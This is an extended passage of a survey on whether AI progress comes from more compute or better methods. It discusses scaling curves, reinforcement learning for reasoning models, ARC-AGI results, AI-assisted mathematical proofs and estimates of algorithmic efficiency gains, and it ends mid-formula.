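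Even when a new small model beats an old large one, a larger model may still beat a smaller one built with the same methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by grouping thousands of models by pretraining compute and release date. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. On all six tests they fitted, this score rose with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

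On four of the tests, including MMLU-Pro, the best score for a given amount of compute hardly changed from one group of models to the next, but in mathematics it kept rising. Hooker's claim that methods are replacing compute therefore seems to hold for some abilities more than others. However, the groups covered only the period up to March 2025, and the models also differed in ways other than compute.

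Some of the techniques that Hooker credits, such as distillation, also depend on somebody having trained a larger model first.

Hooker has since founded Adaption Labs, which aims to build AI systems that use less computing power. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Hooker as saying that most laboratories won't make their models four times larger each year because of "saturation in the architecture". Hooker now has a financial interest in whether scaling can continue, as do the executives who deny that there is a wall.

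### Two extrapolated limits

Neil Thompson, whose study of chess and Go appeared earlier, also tried to calculate when deep learning would become too expensive. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) presented the analysis, first published in a 2020 paper, to a wider audience. It argued from statistical theory that making a model *k* times better takes at least *k*^2 times as much data and *k*^4 times as much compute. Data from over 1,000 papers suggested that compute had grown even faster in practice. In image recognition, it had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 2^9, or 512, times the compute.

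If the trend of recent years had continued, the error on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, would have fallen to 5% by 2025. Thompson and colleagues estimated that this would take 10^28 FLOP and cost $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to spend that much. They predicted that researchers would either find more efficient methods or give up, and that progress would slow.

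ImageNet results did fall behind the trend. Google's CoCa model, which set a record in 2022, still had an error of 9%. But the test had also become less informative, since about 6% of its reference labels are wrong, and a model that identified every object correctly would be marked wrong on many of those images. An error of 5% may therefore be a poor target.

Thompson and colleagues' broader warning about cost has held up less well. They gave the $4 million spent on training GPT-3 as an example of how expensive the field was becoming. The largest training runs now cost more than 100 times as much, and companies keep paying because they expect general-purpose models to be worth far more than a slightly better image classifier. The calculation was a reasonable estimate of the cost of improving image classifiers, but it didn't account for how much companies would pay for more general models.

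*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) made a similar projection for MMLU-Pro. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95% and concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points. Shukla also treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence and inferred that scale alone would not get much further.

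The calculation has serious weaknesses. Shukla fitted the curve to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points cannot determine how high an S-shaped curve will rise. Anthropic has not published Claude's training compute, so its point is partly a guess. The curve also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.18.

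Scores on a test with a maximum must flatten even if the models keep improving at the same rate. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose each new model solves everything the last one solved, and perhaps more. The share of tasks solved then cannot fall, and it cannot exceed 100%. Future gains can't add up to more than the share still unsolved, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. If one model scores 90%, its successors can add at most 10 points in total.

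The same thing happened with expected scores in chess, where equal gains in Elo rating added less and less to a score that was already high. Going from 90% to 95% on a test halves the number of mistakes but adds only five percentage points to the score. Older tests often have this problem. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of AI benchmarks show signs of saturation, and that the proportion rises as they age.

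By the end of 2025 the best models scored about 90% on MMLU-Pro, so the test could measure little further improvement. Measures without a fixed maximum continued to rise. One is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. A flat MMLU-Pro curve was therefore a poor guide to how far AI could still improve. However, much of the increase in time horizons may have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of larger pretraining runs, so it does not show that pretraining returns have held up.

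## Experiments and results with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied more and more on two other uses of compute. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries problems and a program rewards good results. In *inference scaling*, the finished model uses more compute on each problem. A *reasoning model* combines the two, because reinforcement learning trains it to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

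### How developers train a reasoning model

Training starts from a *base model*, usually one that has only been through pretraining. The developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical procedure:

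1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A checking program gives each solution a reward of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions from each one's reward.
4. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.
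5. The updated model moves on to other problems.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right solution counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, they all count as 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will get all 16 wrong about 85% of the time. AlphaZero rarely had this difficulty because it played against itself, and one side usually wins even when both play badly.

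At first, reinforcement learning used much less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its model o1 and that model's successor, o3.

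### Using more compute on each problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, so that it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A developer can also have the model make many separate attempts, then use a checker to find the good ones. In the most elaborate systems, many copies of a model work as *agents* that use tools, divide up a task and build on each other's results.

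If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and 300 attempts give about 95%.

That gain is useful only if someone can tell which answers are right. A user who picks one of the 100 answers at random is still right only 1% of the time. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. An imperfect checker also limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time, and making more attempts would not improve that figure.

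A reliable checker helps even more when it can check each part of a solution separately. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right in 10% of attempts. An attempt at the whole proof would then succeed only once in 10^20 tries. If the checker can confirm each step before the model starts the next, the model needs about 10 attempts per step, or 200 in total. This avoids the combinatorial explosion, but only if somebody has already found the right 20 steps.

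### OpenAI's o1 and Ord's estimates

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, with one attempt at each. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring program raised it to 93%.

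OpenAI published two graphs in which o1's score rose steadily as compute multiplied, one varying the compute for reinforcement learning and the other the compute for answering (inference). In October 2025 Toby Ord, who had earlier described the scaling paradox, compared their slopes. The graphs had no numbers for compute, but Ord judged from the logarithmic axes that each covered about a hundredfold increase. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain.

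| Improvement | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A small gain | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on the AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Equal to 100 times the pretraining compute | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

OpenAI's later graph for o3 fits the second row, since about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%. The third row is much less certain. Ord assumed that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth 100 times the training compute, and cited Jones's Hex experiments as part of the evidence. But in those experiments, 15 times the inference compute was worth 10 times the training compute, so 100 times the training compute would correspond to only 225 times the inference compute. Squaring 225 to convert it to reinforcement learning gives about 50,000 times instead of a million.

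Ord mainly argued that scaling up reinforcement learning becomes more expensive as its share of training compute grows. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. When the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and as reinforcement learning's share grows further, that factor approaches ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump before the cheap gains ended. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

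These estimates come from a few graphs, mostly from one company and one exam, and they assume that training methods stay the same. It is also hard to separate the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, but the models could use longer chains productively only because of reinforcement learning, so some of the gain needed both, as with chess hardware and software.

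AI systems improved quickly in the year after Ord wrote, including on long tasks. This is evidence against any version of his argument that implies progress should already have slowed sharply. But it does not refute the exchange rates, because developers changed their methods, base models and compute at the same time.

### A fitted curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and kept back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt each test problem 16 times and recorded the average share of right answers. These results followed an S-shaped curve:

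*R* = *R*0 + (*A* − *R*0)/(1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of correct answers after training with compute *C*, and *R*0 is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute, *C*mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The model's later results closely matched the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 64.5% and *B* was 1.7. At that value of *B*, a model trained with ten times *C*mid has already made about 98% of its possible gain, so another tenfold increase in compute would add almost nothing.

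These returns diminish much more sharply than in pretraining. This is partly because a score cannot exceed 100%, though this curve flattened well before that. The form of the curve is also an assumption. A power law fitted to the same results predicted a ceiling of 100%, which the rest of the run contradicted.

The ceiling applies only to a fixed model, a fixed set of problems and a fixed training method, and several changes raised it:

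- More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison.
- A different formula for turning rewards into parameter changes raised it substantially.
- Longer reasoning during training slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.
- Larger batches of problems had a similar effect.
- A larger base model overtook the final score of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute.

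Other changes, such as averaging or rescaling rewards differently, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones. Developers who chose methods based on small experiments could therefore end up with a lower ceiling and mistake it for a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

How much each change helped also depended on which others were in place. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final method, most versions reached nearly the same performance ceiling, but more slowly. More precise arithmetic made a large difference to the original method but almost none to the improved one, at least in the smaller model.

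This is good evidence both that a fixed method eventually stops producing gains and that modest changes can restart progress. But neither the small model nor its training set is typical of the largest projects. The model was also trained repeatedly on the same problems, so new and harder ones might also have raised the level at which it stopped improving.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

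If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, the limits of pretraining are also the limits of reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is the case using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt, *pass@k* measures reliability, and with hundreds it comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

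Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

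Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

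Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. They looked at 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had answered correctly but nearly always got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, produced a model that beat its base model however many attempts they were given. This is presumably because the stronger model's solutions included methods that the weaker one would not have found.

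Later studies examined the effects of this training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in more detail. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the total number solved. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but as training continued, the model lost more and more of the problems it had been able to solve. The total can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. When the researchers restricted training to problems that the model had failed in a first round of eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

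Failing 256 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the abilities that seem new could therefore be ones the model already had but rarely showed.

Studies of what happens inside the models also report different effects of training, but their results are compatible because they concern different features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable at the start of training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model was likely to give, but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

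*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the dispute less important. As Sinha and colleagues calculated for long tasks, a small gain in accuracy per step can make a large difference. If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost always fail. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of single attempts. The model can then solve problems it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

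The loss of rare solutions matters more for systems that use many attempts and a checker. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and recommends training that protects rare solutions as well as reinforcing common ones. The other weakness is that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this, arguing that training on a planned sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not.

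Yue and colleagues were probably right about the methods and mostly small models they tested. Their result looks less like a permanent limit now that choosing problems differently has partly overcome it. They had suggested better exploration and more training as possible remedies.

### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve kinds of problems it has not seen. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so knowing many past solutions should not help much.

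GPT-4o scored about 5% on this version. In December 2024 the foundation that runs the test reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. At the same price per unit of compute, that would be about $3,400 per puzzle, and the foundation later thought the true costs might be ten times higher. The extra compute roughly halved the errors, but the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 with 6 attempts was larger.

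The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was much harder for AI systems, although untrained people could solve its puzzles. The foundation also runs a contest for small systems that work offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. It also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public ranking. Improvements this large at low cost must owe a great deal to better methods.

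One such method is the *refinement loop*, which ARC Prize (2025) described as the theme of that year's progress. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* gives an example from the company Poetiq. A language model writes a program to solve the puzzle, and Poetiq's system runs the program, checks the result, corrects errors and combines several independent runs. The system can check programs against the puzzle's example grids, because any program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

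ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time, so trying every possible action leads to a low score. But the system can do any amount of computation between actions.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% by July. Much of the later improvement came from the *harness*, the software that manages what a model remembers and how it acts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it during a game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a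 program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. However, Zeng and colleagues also reran the difficult games with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, so the method was not the only thing that changed. The public games are also easier to prepare for than the hidden ones used in the official ranking.

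By November 2026 the leading models had almost reached the maximum on all three versions. The table gives the best result from each of four developers on ARC Prize's ranking:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

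The harness still makes a large difference to scores. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, but 70.3% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

More reasoning sometimes reduced the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored 38.6% with the standard harness at the medium reasoning setting, in a test that cost $48,090. At the highest setting it scored 62.7% for $26,098, because it needed fewer moves to finish each game. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it beat that result on both score and cost, reaching 99.9% for $18,817.

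AI systems soon beat ARC-AGI, but not by brute force alone. The ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, intended to test the ability to invent new ideas.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a *proof assistant* such as Lean can be an almost perfect checker. It is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, a proof that passes is correct, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

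On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that was about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. Agent-hours don't measure compute in FLOP, because agents differ greatly in how much they calculate in an hour.

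The amount of human guidance is in dispute. According to the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On Buckmaster's account, people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out, though the agents may have done more of the discovery themselves if OpenAI is right.

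On November 20, Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Human guidance clearly mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise reports that, in the autumn's results generally, people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

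The length of a proof is a poor measure of the compute needed to find it. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines, posted five days after the first.

Both results show that search with a reliable checker can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but not how much of the success came from compute. OpenAI combined a new model, a way of coordinating agents, a proof checker and a very large number of attempts. To separate their effects, someone would have to repeat the search with 100 agents instead of 10,000, or with the same number running an older model. For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison would also have to include Claude working without Alpöge's strategy, because a good plan can save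 more work than any realistic increase in compute could supply, as the 20-step example showed.

A smaller test comes closer to such a comparison. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems in mathematics without human help. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model many times, answered nine correctly for $1,888. It cost about 52 times as much and got two more answers right, although it changed the procedure as well as the amount of compute. Another system, which used the weaker model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none. Ten problems are too few for precise conclusions, but on these problems extra inference compute did not make up for a weaker model.

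## Estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

First Proof could test a few systems on the same ten problems. It is harder to separate the effects of compute and methods on a decade of progress in language models, because developers increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, as chess programmers did.

Most studies estimate how much less compute newer methods need to match older ones, then multiply that gain by actual compute to get effective compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

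share due to methods = log 3/log 12 ≈ 44%

Compute accounts for the other 56%. Like most published estimates, this calculation assumes that the newer method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

### Progress up to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and tested on standard collections of text. They then adapted Hoffmann's formula for the loss, letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

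*L* = *A*/(*N* × *e*^(*aY*))^*α* + *B*/(*D* × *e*^(*bY*))^*β*

*Y* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss *E*, which could not be estimated well from the data.

The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, which is usually rounded to three. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. By this estimate, the growth in actual compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

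Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the improvements could have come. This deals with the earlier problem of dividing the credit between Rebel and its hardware. With this method, they attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

The researchers warned that no pair of models in their data showed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. The 22,000 figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. They also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

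### Epoch AI's newer estimates

A single test can rarely measure a decade of progress, because models soon reach the maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 38 tests and 179 models on one scale. As with Elo ratings, a model's expected score depends on the difference between two numbers, its capability and the test's difficulty. The study then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability fell.

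Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from February 2026, is researcher Anson Ho's best guess, which also accounts for training after pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives some of the highest estimates.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
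| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), two other methods | 10 and 20 times | 2 to 400 and 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16 times (median), 60 times (weighted average) | |
| Epoch AI (2026), best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

If compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold annual efficiency gain means that methods supply a third of the growth in effective compute. Their share rises to 62% with a tenfold gain and 74% with a fiftyfold gain.

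The ranges are wide partly because companies publish little about their training compute, especially for reinforcement learning. Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, compute efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

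Ho's 2024 model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could change the estimate considerably in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Estimates also vary widely with the level of performance chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

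### Catching up and moving ahead

Many of the high estimates measure how little compute a developer needs to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached. MIRI, for example, tracked the models that reached each level with the least training compute. Methods that reduce compute in this way, such as distillation, do not necessarily help anyone reach a new level.

Similar estimates may measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that better algorithms make models about three times cheaper to run each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this gain comes mostly from distillation, so its similarity to Ho's estimate of a threefold gain in training efficiency does not confirm either figure.

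In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro with their training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew about 5,000 times. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. For major developers, however, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50.

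The figure of 5,000 probably exaggerates the growth in compute. It starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, used far more compute. It ends with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The regression also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If some methods help large models more, the regression can attribute part of their benefit to compute.

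### Better algorithms or better data

A tenfold yearly gain would have made DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by the two models' fairly similar designs. Better data may explain it. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers had gained more from filtering text and generating training examples than from changing their algorithms.

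For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, as measured by ten fairly easy tests.

Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. If the two gains had been fully independent, their combined gain would have been about 44 times. Even 44 is far below the 729 times that a threefold yearly gain would produce over the same period.

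Patel and Han think this may understate the value of work on models. Much of that work prevents large training runs from breaking down, which saves little compute in a small run but makes a much larger one possible. Better filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiment therefore shows that data mattered a great deal at small scale, but it can't determine the split between data and model work in the largest models.

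### Which innovations made the difference

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

- New *activation functions*, the formulas that determine each artificial neuron's output, brought small gains. So did new *positional encodings*, which represent the order of the tokens.
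- Different *learning-rate schedules*, which set how much the parameters change at each stage of training, made almost no difference.
- Changes in *normalisation*, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, and in the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, each saved somewhat more, but less than a factor of two.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain in total. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain, so the benefits overlapped. They then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. That raised the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too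 small.

They next varied the scale. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with four later improvements removed, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the loss above an irreducible level of 1.9:

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

The exponent for the retro transformer was 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later improvements saved roughly the same factor at every scale. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. According to these formulas, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. The measured advantage was 7.9 times at about 10^15 FLOP and 29 times at about 3 × 10^16. (The figures of 6.3 and 26 given earlier come from a previous version of the paper.)

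The other change that mattered more at large scale was the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of training models to measure it. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan studied and grows at larger ones.

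Extending all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain (logarithmic) | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 times | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% | Yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% | Assumed not to |
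| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% | |

Two changes account for 88% of the estimated gain, and both depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together might bring only about a 20-fold gain. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that a decade of Moore's law would bring, assuming a doubling every two years.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale measurements, which it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. The Chinchilla part uses Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice. Ho's total is 6.5 times the central estimate, and better data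 might explain the difference.

Scale may matter even more than the table suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grew with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of 2. Other improvements lose value as compute grows. In another study Forethought cites, filtering the training data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute.

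The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried. The exact share is uncertain, but there is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

### Why methods and compute are not separate factors

When a method's advantage grows with scale, an increase in compute can look like an improvement in methods.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise built in the same way. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2 times when compared with ordinary transformers. The series introduces no new methods, so the apparent growth comes from the choice of LSTMs as the baseline.

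A forecaster may not notice the difference between the two accounts while compute grows steadily. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that in its model, adding progress of this kind is equivalent to multiplying one of the growth rates by a constant. The forecasts differ only if compute growth speeds up or slows down, which is the case that matters for the argument about a limit.

### A model in which capability stagnates

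Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating. An appendix considers what happens if better methods need more compute. The usual model is

*C* = *A* × *T*

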